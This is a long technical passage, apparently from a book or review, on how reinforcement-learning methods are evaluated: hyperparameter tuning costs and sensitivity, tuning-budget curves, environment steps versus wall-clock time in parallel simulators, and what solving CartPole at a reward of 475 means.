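On Acrobot, the ranking of methods was wrong in more than one in five simulated papers, even with 30 runs per configuration, six times as many as Haarnoja and colleagues used for SAC. A ranking counts as wrong if a single pair is swapped, so near ties probably explain some of these errors. The number of runs needed differs greatly between tasks, and ten were enough on CartPole.

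The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS) avoids choosing a setting for each task. The conference version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls it the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Run every configuration of a method a few times on every task.
2. Convert each score to a common scale, namely the share of all runs on that task, by any method with any configuration, that scored lower.
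3. Choose the one configuration with the highest average across tasks.
4. Run that configuration many more times on every task and report those results.

With three runs per configuration in the first step and 250 in the last, all 10,000 simulated applications of the CHS found the correct overall order. Three runs per task are enough because the choice is based on an average over six tasks, which gives 18 runs per configuration. The whole procedure took 1,762 hours of processor time, about 1,100 of them for the final evaluation. Conventional tuning with ten runs took 2,208 hours.

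But the overall CHS ranking shows how the methods compare when each must use one setting everywhere, and the rankings on individual tasks were much less consistent. The variant of DQN looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. This matters much more to someone who cannot tune than to someone who will tune for one task anyway. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises against aggregate scores altogether, partly because hyperparameter sensitivity and the resulting ranking vary so much between environments.

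The CHS is well suited to general questions about a method, such as whether DDPG explores better when its random noise is correlated from one step to the next. Researchers had disagreed about this. Patterson and colleagues tested 36 configurations on 28 simulated-robot tasks with three runs each, then ran each version's best configuration 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference between correlated and uncorrelated noise.

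Researchers can save computation by tuning on a few tasks and keeping the chosen setting for the rest, as Atari researchers have done with five of 57 games. But when Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of their six tasks, the ranking depended heavily on which two they drew, even with 100 runs per configuration. Requiring one setting for all tasks is stricter. Outside reinforcement learning, one set of rules in AlgoPerf, a competition for neural-network training methods that *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses, requires a single configuration to succeed on nine workloads.

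### How much a method depends on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the difference between the two kinds of tuning into a measure. Let Γ(e, h) be a method's score on task e with configuration h, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results on that task is 0 and the 95th is 1. The method's *hyperparameter sensitivity* is

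Φ = average over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [average over e of Γ(e, h)].

The first term is the score with a separate setting for each task, and the second is the score with the best shared setting. Suppose a method has three settings, which score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 on one task and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 on another. Separate tuning gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best shared setting is the third, which averages 0.70, so Φ = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. A paper that reports only 0.85 doesn't show how much of that score came from fitting the settings to each task.

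Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or its learning signals. For each method, they tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, 625 configurations in all. They ran each configuration 200 times, for three million steps, on each of five simulated-robot tasks, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. No variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. The three that rescale PPO's estimate of how good an action was all scored higher when tuned separately for each task, so a paper that tuned this way would have reported them as improvements. All three also increased sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than performance did.

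Two methods can have the same Φ even if one has a single difficult setting and the other has a dozen that interact, so Adkins and colleagues also count how few hyperparameters must be tuned for each task to keep 95% of the score reached by tuning them all for each task. Some variants gained little after the third hyperparameter, while others improved almost steadily up to the fourth, and the ranking of variants could change with the number tuned. Both measures depend on the chosen tasks and on how fine the grid is. Someone could make a method look robust by adding easy tasks on which every setting does well, although the rescaling would partly counteract this.

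### Scores plotted against the tuning budget

Giving every method the same tuning budget compares them only at that budget. If one method does well with its first few configurations and another overtakes it after a hundred, their ranking depends on the budget chosen. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, therefore recommended plotting the expected score against the number of policies the user can test. For two of the methods they examined, the preferred method changed at a budget of eight policies.

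In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and needs the environment only for testing. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, made the test conditions more realistic. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that nobody can quietly change the range for each task. They draw configurations at random from these ranges, train 20 policies and record the returns of many test episodes for each. They then simulate a user who has eight of the policies and a limited number of tests, each of which shows the return of one episode. The user chooses the next policy to test by a standard rule that mostly favours high scores so far but sometimes returns to policies with few tests. After each test, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.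 Averaging these records over 500 simulations gives a curve of performance against the number of tests.

Some curves dip, which means that a user who runs a few more tests does worse. On one Hopper dataset, a method called ReBRAC produced a cluster of policies that were mediocre on average but had higher best episodes than the policies with better averages. After one lucky episode, such a policy looks like the best one. This is selection bias again, at the level of single episodes. No method came first everywhere. ReBRAC led at some budget on five of the nine datasets, and another method, IQL, did so on four.

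The curve also shows when further tuning brings little improvement. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows this protocol, the new method reached a success rate of 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200.

The ranking of methods can keep changing after their tuning curves level off. Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies with ten offline and imitation-learning methods, using about 200 trials for most combinations of method and dataset. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the final ranking kept improving more gradually. Results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of method and dataset, and in 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So a small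 budget should go first to trying more configurations, and then to running more seeds once the search has found good configurations.

These curves count test episodes because offline training requires no interaction with the environment. In online reinforcement learning, every configuration must collect its own training data, so the horizontal axis must also include the environment steps used for training.

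### Charging the search to the method

In their position paper *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, Tang and Zhang argue that every claim about sample efficiency should include the data used for tuning. In supervised learning, all configurations can train on the same examples and be compared on the same validation set. The amount of data needed to choose reliably among them grows only with the logarithm of their number, which doubles between 9 and 81 configurations. In online reinforcement learning, a user with T episodes and M configurations can give each configuration only T/M episodes. Since M grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, each additional hyperparameter multiplies the number of episodes needed.

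Tang and Zhang prove that no search strategy is guaranteed to beat an even split of the episodes if it treats the method as a black box, seeing its results but not using its internal workings. With 81 configurations and 81,000 episodes, an even split gives each configuration 1,000. No black-box search can guarantee more than a 50% chance of matching what the best configuration would achieve on its own in 2,000. The proof assumes that configurations cannot share data and that the search cannot safely drop one early, because a configuration that learns slowly at first might end up the best.

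From this they derive the *effective sample complexity*,

effective sample complexity = M × T_best,

where M is the number of configurations and T_best the number of episodes the best one needs to reach a chosen performance. The other configurations count as if each had used as many episodes as the best.

Tang and Zhang compare three methods that share PPO's clipped objective but estimate how good an action was in different ways. GRPO has no critic and compares the reward that followed the action with the batch average. Plain PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from that reward. PPO with generalised advantage estimation (GAE) uses the weighted sum of surprises from the previous section, which adds the hyperparameter λ. With three values per hyperparameter, there are 3² = 9 configurations for GRPO, 3³ = 27 for plain PPO and 3⁴ = 81 for PPO with GAE.

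To break even, PPO with GAE must learn three times as fast as plain PPO (81 × T_GAE = 27 × T_PPO) and nine times as fast as GRPO.

| Method | Configurations | Episodes for the best one, at break-even | Effective sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9 | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Plain PPO | 27 | 3,000 | 81,000 |
| PPO with GAE | 81 | 1,000 | 81,000 |

If GAE only halved the number of episodes PPO needs, to 1,500, PPO with GAE would have an effective sample complexity of 121,500, which is 50% higher than plain PPO's. A conventional paper would report the same result as a twofold speedup.

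Tang and Zhang ran every configuration ten times, for three million steps each, on five simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo: Hopper, Ant, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, for a total of 5,850 runs across these three methods. They set the target at the 90th percentile of returns across all methods and configurations. In the usual comparison, with each method at its best configuration, PPO with GAE came first, plain PPO second and GRPO last. When tuning effort was counted, plain PPO came first. It also led on a companion measure based on the reward collected during learning. GRPO still came last, despite having the smallest grid, and on two tasks it never reached the target, which makes its effective sample complexity infinite. Having fewer hyperparameters to tune is therefore no advantage if none of the settings works well enough.

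### How far the charge holds

The theorem describes the worst case, and searches in practice are usually easier. Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones to fall behind soon after training began, so a search can drop bad configurations early. Suppose it trains 81 configurations for 1/27 of the full length, the best 27 for 1/9, the best nine for 1/3 and the best three to the end, starting from scratch each time. Each of the four rounds takes as much training as three full runs, so the total is 12 full runs instead of 81. The same scheme takes nine full runs for 27 configurations and six full runs for nine configurations. PPO with GAE would then need to be only a third faster than plain PPO to make up for its larger search, instead of three times as fast.

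Early stopping relies on early scores predicting later ones. Eimer and colleagues saw large differences between seeds during training, which can make a short run misleading. A low learning rate may also score poorly at first but best in the end. Early stopping therefore saves computation at the risk of selecting poor settings, a risk that varies by task.

The condition that configurations share no data also restricts some methods more than others. SAC is off-policy, so several SAC configurations could in principle train from a common replay buffer, but a black-box search excludes this by definition.

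Practitioners also usually keep most settings from earlier tasks and search over a few. Tang and Zhang's experiments support this habit. When they fixed some hyperparameters across the five tasks and tuned the others, scores that account for tuning effort generally got worse as they tuned more. They recommend tuning one or two hyperparameters. However, they chose the fixed values using results from the same five tasks, while a user with a new task would have to guess them. In the CHS experiments, tuning on two of the six tasks gave poor results, which suggests that the guess can go wrong. Adkins and colleagues also found substantial sensitivity even among five fairly similar robot tasks.

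Fixing the value of λ matters especially when comparing plain PPO with PPO with GAE. Plain PPO is equivalent to setting λ = 1, where the critic's intermediate predictions in the GAE formula cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus the prediction for the current state. The experiment therefore compares one fixed value of λ, which needs no search, with a search over 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the experimenter fixed λ at 0.9 instead, or at the Stable-Baselines3 default of 0.95, PPO with GAE would also have 27 configurations, and the comparison would depend only on learning speed. The result is evidence against searching over λ anew for every task, which is a weaker conclusion than that plain PPO is the more efficient method.

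The multiplier depends on how many values the grid has for each hyperparameter. With two values, PPO with GAE would have to learn twice as fast as plain PPO. With the five that Adkins and colleagues used, it would have to learn five times as fast, although neither method would have changed. A random search with 50 trials for each method would make the multiplier one. The method with more hyperparameters would still be at a disadvantage, because 50 trials cover its larger space more thinly and would probably find a worse setting, but the experiment would measure that disadvantage instead of assuming it.

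However, Tang and Zhang calculate effective sample complexity from the same ten-run averages they use to choose the best configuration. The fastest of 81 noisy averages benefits more from luck than the fastest of 27, so rerunning the chosen configurations with new seeds would probably widen plain PPO's lead.

Their central point does not depend on the grid. Someone who must tune on a physical robot uses environment steps on every failed configuration, and a speedup measured only on the winning run leaves those steps out. An author can report them without assuming a grid by adding up all the environment steps used in the search, including those in trials stopped early, and giving this total for each method next to the steps that the final configuration needed.

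## Why can a method be faster in wall-clock time and slower in environment steps?

A method that needs few environment steps saves time on a physical robot, but in a simulator each step can take almost no time, because a graphics processor (GPU) can run thousands of copies of a task in parallel. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) reports training PPO on one GPU at more than 700,000 steps per second on a pole-balancing task, and SAC at about 31,000 on the same task and model of GPU. To finish first, SAC would have to learn the task in less than a twenty-third of PPO's steps.

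### Units of cost

One environment step can contain several smaller simulator steps. Atari experiments usually repeat each action for four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps, and confusing the two causes a fourfold error. In a robot-arm task from Zakka and colleagues, the agent chooses an action 20 times per second while the physics advances in 5-millisecond intervals, so each environment step contains ten physics updates.

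| Unit | What it counts | What can differ at the same count |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Actions taken during training | Time per step, amount of learning per step |
| Frames | Images the game produces | The number of actions, if the repeat setting differs |
| Episodes | Attempts at the task | Their length |
| Gradient updates | Changes to the network's weights | Size of the network, data per update, amount of new data |
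| Wall-clock time | Elapsed real time | Hardware, software, number of processors |
| Compute | Processor-hours, arithmetic operations or energy | Elapsed time, if more processors share the work |

The number of gradient updates is not very informative on its own, because one update may use 64 stored steps and a small network while another uses 2,048 steps and a large one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting it with the number of environment steps, the amount of data per update, the number of passes over each batch and whether the method reuses old data.

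Training can also take less wall-clock time but use more compute. Zakka and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, using the same hyperparameters on different machines. Training took about 2,080 seconds on one consumer GPU (an RTX 4090) and about 670 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs (H100s). The larger machine was about three times as fast but used about 5,360 GPU-seconds, compared with 2,080 on the smaller one, and its GPUs are more expensive. On a simpler walking task, the choice of machine made no material difference.

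### A formula for elapsed time

The elapsed time of a run has three parts:

T = T_setup + N/v + T_eval,

where T_setup is the time for loading and compiling the program, N the number of environment steps, v the throughput in steps per second (learning included), and T_eval the time spent on test episodes. If set-up and evaluation are short, the wall-clock speedup of method A over method B is

T_B/T_A = (N_B/N_A) × (v_A/v_B).

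The difference in wall-clock time between two methods depends on the advantage in steps, which papers on sample efficiency report, and on the ratio of their throughputs, measured in environment steps per second. A method that needs a quarter of the steps is faster in wall-clock time only if its throughput is more than a quarter of the other method's.

Sometimes the second factor is close to one, so a saving in steps gives a similar saving in time. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts episodes in the parallel copies of the environment at different times instead of all together. This adds almost no work per step, and on three robot tasks the agents also reached high success rates sooner in wall-clock time. In other cases, a method takes longer per step but saves enough steps to make up for it. The agent in *MIRA* (2026) occasionally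 queries a language model for guidance. Waiting for the answers slightly increases its time per step, but it reaches a return of 0.5 earlier because it wastes less time exploring.

The average time per step, 1/v, is the sum of the time spent simulating the environment, choosing an action and learning. Speeding up one part helps only in proportion to its share. Zakka and colleagues measured these shares for PPO on a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees images instead of numbers. Physics took 2% of the time, rendering 6%, choosing actions 1% and learning 91%, so doubling the speed of the physics would shorten training by about 1%. A simulator's advertised speed is therefore a poor guide to the throughput of a training run. With random actions and no images, the simulator alone ran at 1.37 million steps per second, but training ran at 31,300.

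When the simulator is slow, a method that computes faster may save little wall-clock time. The 2026 monograph *Reinforcement Learning* compares Diffusion-QL with Consistency-AC, which chooses actions and updates its networks more quickly. On one version of Half-Cheetah, a million steps of online training took 9.1 hours with Diffusion-QL and 8.8 hours with Consistency-AC, a difference well within the variation between runs. Consistency-AC saved more time in offline training, which needed no simulation while the agent learned.

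### Four times fewer steps, twice the time

In *E2DRL*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to crawl under obstacles and walk around them. They compared PPO with Soft Analytic Policy Optimization (SAPO), which relies on a *differentiable* simulator, one that computes both the result of an action and how that result would change if the action were slightly different. PPO has to estimate from many noisy attempts which actions helped. SAPO simulates 12 steps, then works backwards through the physics calculations to find how to change the policy. SAPO learns more from each step, but each step takes longer to compute because the computer must store the calculations and retrace them.

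Fan and colleagues trained both methods with the same rewards, network designs and obstacles, using 128 parallel copies of the environment and one RTX 4090. They ran five seeds per method and used three measures of how much training each needed to converge.

| Criterion | SAPO steps | PPO steps | PPO steps ÷ SAPO steps | SAPO time | PPO time | SAPO time ÷ PPO time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate stops rising | 16.0 million | 67.0 million | 4.2 | 344 min | 166 min | 2.1 |
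| Reward stops rising | 17.0 million | 53.0 million | 3.1 | 366 min | 130 min | 2.8 |
| Reward stays above 90 | 10.5 million | 60.0 million | 5.7 | 226 min | 147 min | 1.5 |

Take the first row, which Fan and colleagues chose as their main result because it measures the task itself. SAPO's 344 minutes are 20,640 seconds, so its throughput was 16,000,000/20,640 = 775 steps per second, or 1.29 milliseconds per step. PPO's was 67,000,000/9,960 = 6,727 steps per second, or 0.15 milliseconds per step. The formula then gives SAPO a wall-clock speedup of

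(67/16) × (775/6,727) = 4.19 × 0.115 = 0.48.

A "speedup" of 0.48 means that SAPO took 2.1 times as long. Fan and colleagues state this plainly in their supplement, alongside the fourfold reduction in steps that they also report in the paper's conclusions.

The other two rows give nearly the same throughputs, about 774 steps per second for SAPO and 6,800 for PPO, so the choice of criterion affected the result almost entirely through the number of steps. Depending on the criterion, PPO needed from about three to nearly six times as many steps as SAPO, but SAPO took more time under all three. When each method runs until its own curve flattens, the two may stop at different rewards, and SAPO's final reward was about 1.1 times PPO's. Using a fixed reward of 90 avoids this problem but requires choosing a threshold, which is the subject of the next section.

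#### When the ranking would change

The ranking by time depends on how expensive the simulator is. Suppose every step took x seconds longer for both methods. They would tie when the extra cost of PPO's additional steps equals SAPO's current delay:

x = (T_SAPO − T_PPO)/(N_PPO − N_SAPO) = (20,640 − 9,960)/(67,000,000 − 16,000,000) ≈ 0.0002 seconds.

With an extra 0.2 milliseconds per step, both would finish in about 400 minutes. Because the 128 copies advance together, this means an extra 27 milliseconds each time all of them take a step. Small camera images can add much less time than that. On Zakka and colleagues' robot-arm task, a fast renderer added only about 0.01 milliseconds per step. A much more detailed physics simulation could add more than 0.2 milliseconds, but SAPO would then also have to work backwards through the additional calculations, so the break-even point would be higher.

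On a single robot taking 50 steps per second, the simulator's speed no longer matters. SAPO's 16 million steps would take 3.7 days without a break, and PPO's 67 million would take 15.5 days. PPO would still take about four times as long if we added all the original computing time, which was less than six hours for SAPO and less than three for PPO. This case is hypothetical for SAPO, because it needs derivatives of the physics and a real robot doesn't provide them. The arithmetic applies to any two methods that need these numbers of steps and can learn on a robot.

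PPO also ran on only 128 copies of the environment in this comparison. People who use PPO for robotics often run thousands, which would probably raise its throughput further, though it might then need more steps. Adding copies is harder for SAPO because the GPU must keep each copy's calculations in memory. PPO's time advantage on this GPU may therefore be larger than the measured factor of 2.1.

Extra work of this kind sometimes slows training less. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) compares methods that control simulated fluids. DPC, which also works backwards through the simulator, took 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as the standard methods. PPO and SAC took similar times on most of these tasks, as one would expect when simulating the fluid takes up most of the running time.

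### Why parallel simulation favours PPO

A GPU simulator advances all copies of an environment together. Advancing 1,000 copies can take little longer than advancing one, so the time per environment step falls steeply as copies are added. Once the GPU is fully used, the time to advance them all grows in proportion to the number of copies.

SAC's standard recipe gains little from running many copies of the environment in parallel, because it makes one round of updates for every new step. Suppose one step of simulation takes 1 millisecond and one round of updates takes 5. With a single copy, SAC needs 6 milliseconds per step. If 1,000 copies advance together in 2 milliseconds, simulation takes almost no time per step, but SAC still needs 1,000 rounds of updates, or 5 milliseconds per step. Its throughput rises by only 20%. PPO can collect a much larger batch and divide it into the same number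 of larger portions, so it makes fewer updates per step.

Running more parallel copies of the environment changes the learning as well as the speed. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a maze with either 64 or 256 copies, keeping the total number of environment steps the same. More copies meant fewer but larger updates, and performance generally improved. But more copies can hurt performance if they leave too few updates in a short run, as PPO's large batches did on CartPole. The number of copies is therefore a hyperparameter, and Tao and colleagues recommend a fixed value for each task in their benchmark.

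The best number of environment copies also depends on the machine. *FlashRFCL* (2026) measured how much elapsed time an off-policy method that learns robot tasks from a few demonstrations needed to reach an 80% success rate with different numbers of copies. The time fell sharply at first, then more slowly, and rose again beyond about 1,024 copies, where the benefit of more varied data no longer made up for slower simulation. Other methods can use more copies. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), about 8,000 copies gave rewards similar to the standard setting in substantially less time.

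### The same runs on two axes

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, by Hamed, Naik and colleagues, reports the same training runs in both environment steps and wall-clock time. The researchers trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks with six seeds each. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. PPO used 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one.

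SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned faster in environment steps, but PPO often reached high returns first in wall-clock time. This was particularly clear on finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning. PPO needed more steps than the other two but collected them so quickly that it finished earlier. Final performance varied by task, and on some tasks SAC or TD-MPC2 kept an advantage in both steps and time.

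Hamed and colleagues caution that they compared PPO in its usual parallel configuration with the other two methods in their default ones, so their result doesn't establish that PPO would win if all three used parallel simulation. They name parallel versions of SAC as the obvious next test and cite other researchers' warning that TD-MPC2 becomes less stable with more copies of the environment. SAC may have had a second disadvantage, because all tasks ran in MJX, a simulator written in JAX, which is a framework designed for large parallel calculations. Tao and colleagues found that a single JAX environment could be slower than an ordinary Python version, though thousands running together on a GPU were far faster per environment.

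The two sets of graphs also summarise the runs differently. The graphs against steps highlight the average of the six runs, while the graphs against time highlight the best run and show all six faintly behind it. Highlighting the best run favours a method whose results vary widely. The bold curves therefore differ in both axis and summary. The difference in throughput is probably large enough to explain the main reversals, but using the same summary on both axes would have isolated its effect.

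### Are off-policy methods closing the gap?

SAC's low throughput in these comparisons comes mostly from how its users configure it. *FlashSAC*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, reconfigures it for parallel simulation, collecting data from 1,024 copies of the simulation and making only two updates per 1,024 new steps, instead of one per step. To learn more from each update, it uses batches of 2,048 stored steps and a network with 2.5 million weights, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in typical off-policy methods. It also limits the size of the weights and of the signals inside the network, because large critics otherwise tend to become unstable.

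At these settings, FlashSAC uses each stored step four times on average (2 × 2,048/1,024), compared with 256 times for standard SAC and ten for PPO with its robotics settings. FlashSAC is still off-policy, but it doesn't depend on heavy reuse of the same data.

Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC on 25 tasks in GPU simulators, training it for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million. PPO's training took about three times as much computing time, so PPO processed only about a third more steps per second than FlashSAC. In Zakka and colleagues' experiments, PPO processed 15 to 25 times as many steps per second as SAC, depending on the task. The tasks and machines differ, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable, but FlashSAC closes most of the gap. On tasks with few joints and sensor readings, such as moving a gripper, FlashSAC and PPO performed about equally well. On humanoid robots and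 robot hands, FlashSAC reached higher returns in less time. Kim and colleagues used one FlashSAC configuration for all 25 tasks, apart from the discount factor, while the baselines had settings tuned for each task, so ordinary per-task tuning doesn't explain FlashSAC's advantage.

The largest reported reductions in wall-clock time come from training a humanoid robot in simulation and then testing it in reality. FlashSAC learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, compared with about three hours for PPO. Learning to climb stairs took about four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Kim and colleagues write that both methods shared the same reward coefficients, but in their appendix they list different ones and explain that each method needed its own for stable walking on the real robot. For example, PPO received a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early, while FlashSAC received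 a small bonus for staying upright. The ninefold difference on flat ground is therefore between two complete training set-ups, and the share due to the learning method is unknown.

The best amount of learning per step also depends on the task and the simulator. When Kim and colleagues had only one copy of the environment, they made one update per step, each using 512 stored steps, which was 128 times as much reuse as with parallel simulation. Steps were scarce in that setting, so the extra learning was worthwhile. On the demonstration-based tasks in *FlashRFCL*, very infrequent updates made training take longer in wall-clock time, although Kim and colleagues had found no such slowdown at two updates per 1,024 steps. PPO is therefore no longer the default choice when time is short, but a fast off-policy method needs a configuration that suits the simulator.

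### What an end-to-end time should include

An *end-to-end* measurement runs from a stated starting point to a usable result. Researchers have to state both points, because reasonable choices can change the measured time by hours. Fan and colleagues' 344 minutes, for example, cover the training of a policy that knows the exact position and size of each obstacle. The real robot has only a camera, so they then train a second policy to imitate the first, and a separate component that decides when to use it. That time is right for comparing SAPO with PPO, but someone planning a complete robotics project would need the total.

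*Compilation.* Some programs translate themselves into fast GPU code before training starts. This takes one to three minutes on Zakka and colleagues' tasks and appears as a flat stretch at the start of their wall-clock curves. At the throughputs given above, PPO's budget of 60 million steps on the pole-balancing task takes 84 seconds, and SAC's budget of five million takes 162. Adding two minutes of compilation to each gives 204 and 282 seconds, which reduces the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. These are the times to use up the two budgets, and the methods need not have reached the same return. Compilation hardly matters in a ten-hour run. For short runs, an author should report it separately, since a user who trains repeatedly with the same program may not have to wait for it each time.

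Ten evaluations of 100 1,000-step episodes add a million steps that the agent does not learn from. This adds less than 2% to a PPO run of 60 million steps but doubles the simulation in a SAC run of one million. An author comparing learning speed can exclude evaluation time, but should include it if the method uses the evaluations to decide when to stop or which policy to keep.

Wall-clock time includes data transfer and waiting. When the simulator runs on a CPU and the network on a GPU, observations and actions have to move between them at every step. Running both on the GPU avoids this. The total should also include calls to outside services, such as MIRA's language model, because the agent has to wait for them.

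The same method can take very different times on different hardware or in different software. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* found a difference in training time just from switching between two GPU simulators, MJX and MuJoCo Warp. If one method runs in compiled JAX code and the other in ordinary Python, the difference in their times partly reflects the implementation. A paper also has to describe its hardware consistently. Kim and colleagues state that all their experiments ran on identical hardware with an RTX 5090, but list an A100 for the four-hour stair-climbing run.

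Tuning a method over 50 configurations uses about 50 times the compute of one run, but someone with 50 GPUs can run them all at once and finish in little more time than the slowest run takes. Someone with one robot has to try them one after another. Elapsed time alone doesn't show how much compute a search used, so authors who report it should also report the compute and how many trials ran at once.

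### Timing the parts or the whole run

The most direct way to measure wall-clock time is to start a clock, train the agent and stop the clock when the agent reaches the goal. The total includes delays that nobody thought to measure separately, such as data transfer, competition for the GPU and pauses to save results. It also includes accidental delays, so a method will look worse if another user's program slows the machine during its runs. A single total doesn't show whether a slow method has an expensive learning rule, a slow simulator or badly written code.

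Kim and colleagues estimate wall-clock time by adding two separate measurements. The first is the time spent interacting with the environment, including simulating physics and storing data. They measure this for each task and assume it is the same for every learning method. The second is the time each method takes to choose actions and update its networks. They measure this on only one representative task with numerical observations and one with images, then reuse the results for all other tasks with the same type of observation.

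This protocol reduces the influence of accidental slowdowns and shows where the time goes. A reader with a slower simulator can replace the simulation time and keep the learning time. But the estimate omits work that neither measurement covers, such as compilation or evaluation. The sum can also be too high if the simulator and the learning program run at the same time, or too low if they slow each other down on a shared GPU. Using one task's learning time for all the others ignores differences in observation size. The representative task has 376 numbers per observation, while a drawer-opening task in the same study has 31. Kim and colleagues consider these differences negligible, which is plausible with large networks, where most of the computation happens after the first layer.

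The assumption that a simulation step takes the same time for all methods is less certain. In some simulators, physics takes longer to compute when more objects touch. A policy that often falls over may therefore produce slower steps than one that walks, and it needs more resets. According to Zakka and colleagues, the time per step in MJX depends on how many contacts are possible, so the assumption is safer there.

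Hamed and colleagues use a simpler conversion, multiplying the number of environment steps by the average time per step, measured over a representative part of training. Each method's time curve is then its step curve rescaled by that average. This works well if throughput stays steady, as it did in Fan and colleagues' results. However, it leaves out slow starts and later changes in speed, and it doesn't show how much the duration varied between runs.

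An author can combine the approaches by timing at least a few complete runs of each method and comparing those times with the total for the separately timed parts. If the two agree, readers can use the times for the parts to estimate run times on their own machines. If the complete runs take much longer, the extra time needs an explanation before anyone attributes it to the learning method.

### Which unit to use

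Environment steps are the right unit when each step is expensive, dangerous or slow, as on a physical robot or in a detailed fluid simulation. They are also practical for research because a step count does not depend on GPU speed. Episodes are a better measure when restarting takes the most effort, for instance when a person has to pick up a fallen robot and put it back. Gradient updates help explain why two methods differ, but few users care about them for their own sake.

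Wall-clock time is the right unit when a person is waiting for the result. Training a robot in simulation usually takes many rounds in which a developer writes a reward, trains a policy, finds that the robot has learned something strange and changes the reward. Zakka and colleagues therefore care about the time between specifying a task and seeing what the robot has learned to do. If a run takes ten minutes, a developer can correct the reward several times in an afternoon, whereas a ten-hour run delays the result of each correction until the next day. Compute is more relevant to someone who pays by the GPU-hour or shares a cluster, since using eight GPUs to finish three times sooner may raise the bill.

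None of these units measures how quickly the finished policy acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to make a decision, which is fast enough to reroute network traffic every five seconds but much too slow to schedule transmissions in less than a millisecond.

A paper should report both environment steps and wall-clock time because neither can be calculated from the other without the throughput. It should give them for the same runs and the same success criterion, along with the hardware and the number of parallel copies. A reader can then apply the break-even formula to another simulator. If method A needs fewer steps but more time than method B, A becomes the faster choice once each step costs an additional

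(T_A − T_B)/(N_B − N_A)

seconds for both. For SAPO and PPO, this was 0.2 milliseconds. A paper that reported only the fourfold saving in steps, or only the doubled training time, would leave its readers unable to work this out.

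## What does it mean to solve CartPole at 475?

Measuring training time, in steps or seconds, requires an end point. Many papers use a *reward threshold*, the average return at which a task counts as solved. On CartPole-v1, the pole-balancing task from the comparison of PPO's settings, the threshold is 475 out of a possible 500. Two papers can both report how long a method took to "solve CartPole" at 475 but measure different things, because the threshold doesn't specify how many episodes the experimenter averages or how often they check the average.

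### The task

CartPole was among the first tasks in Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016. The Farama Foundation now maintains it in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, and describes it on the documentation page *Cart Pole*. A free hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track. At every step, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must then push the cart left or right, with the same fixed force in either direction.

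The simulator starts each episode by drawing all four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which leaves the pole within three degrees of upright. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the centre of the cart is more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or 500 steps have passed. The reward of 1 per step includes the step on which the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps the episode lasts. In Google's (2020) port of the CartPole code, each step covers 0.02 seconds of simulated time, so a perfect episode is ten seconds of balancing.

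*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. A fall is a *termination*, because the state of the system ends the episode. Reaching step 500 is a *truncation*, because the time limit ends the episode when the agent could have carried on. The score therefore doesn't reflect what would have happened after step 500. A cart that drifts sideways at 0.2 units per second gets the full 500 points, although it would leave the track about two seconds later.

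### From 195 to 475

The first version, CartPole-v0, stopped after 200 steps and had a threshold of 195. According to *Classic Control*, part of the documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at once, v0 and v1 differ only in the step cap and the threshold. The threshold fell from 97.5% to 95% of the maximum score, but v1 is still harder. A policy that always drops the pole on step 201 gets the maximum score in every v0 episode but averages only 201 on v1, where the threshold is 475.

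The usual criterion for v0 also included a number of episodes. According to the comments in Google's port, the agent has solved the task when its return averages at least 195 over 100 consecutive episodes.

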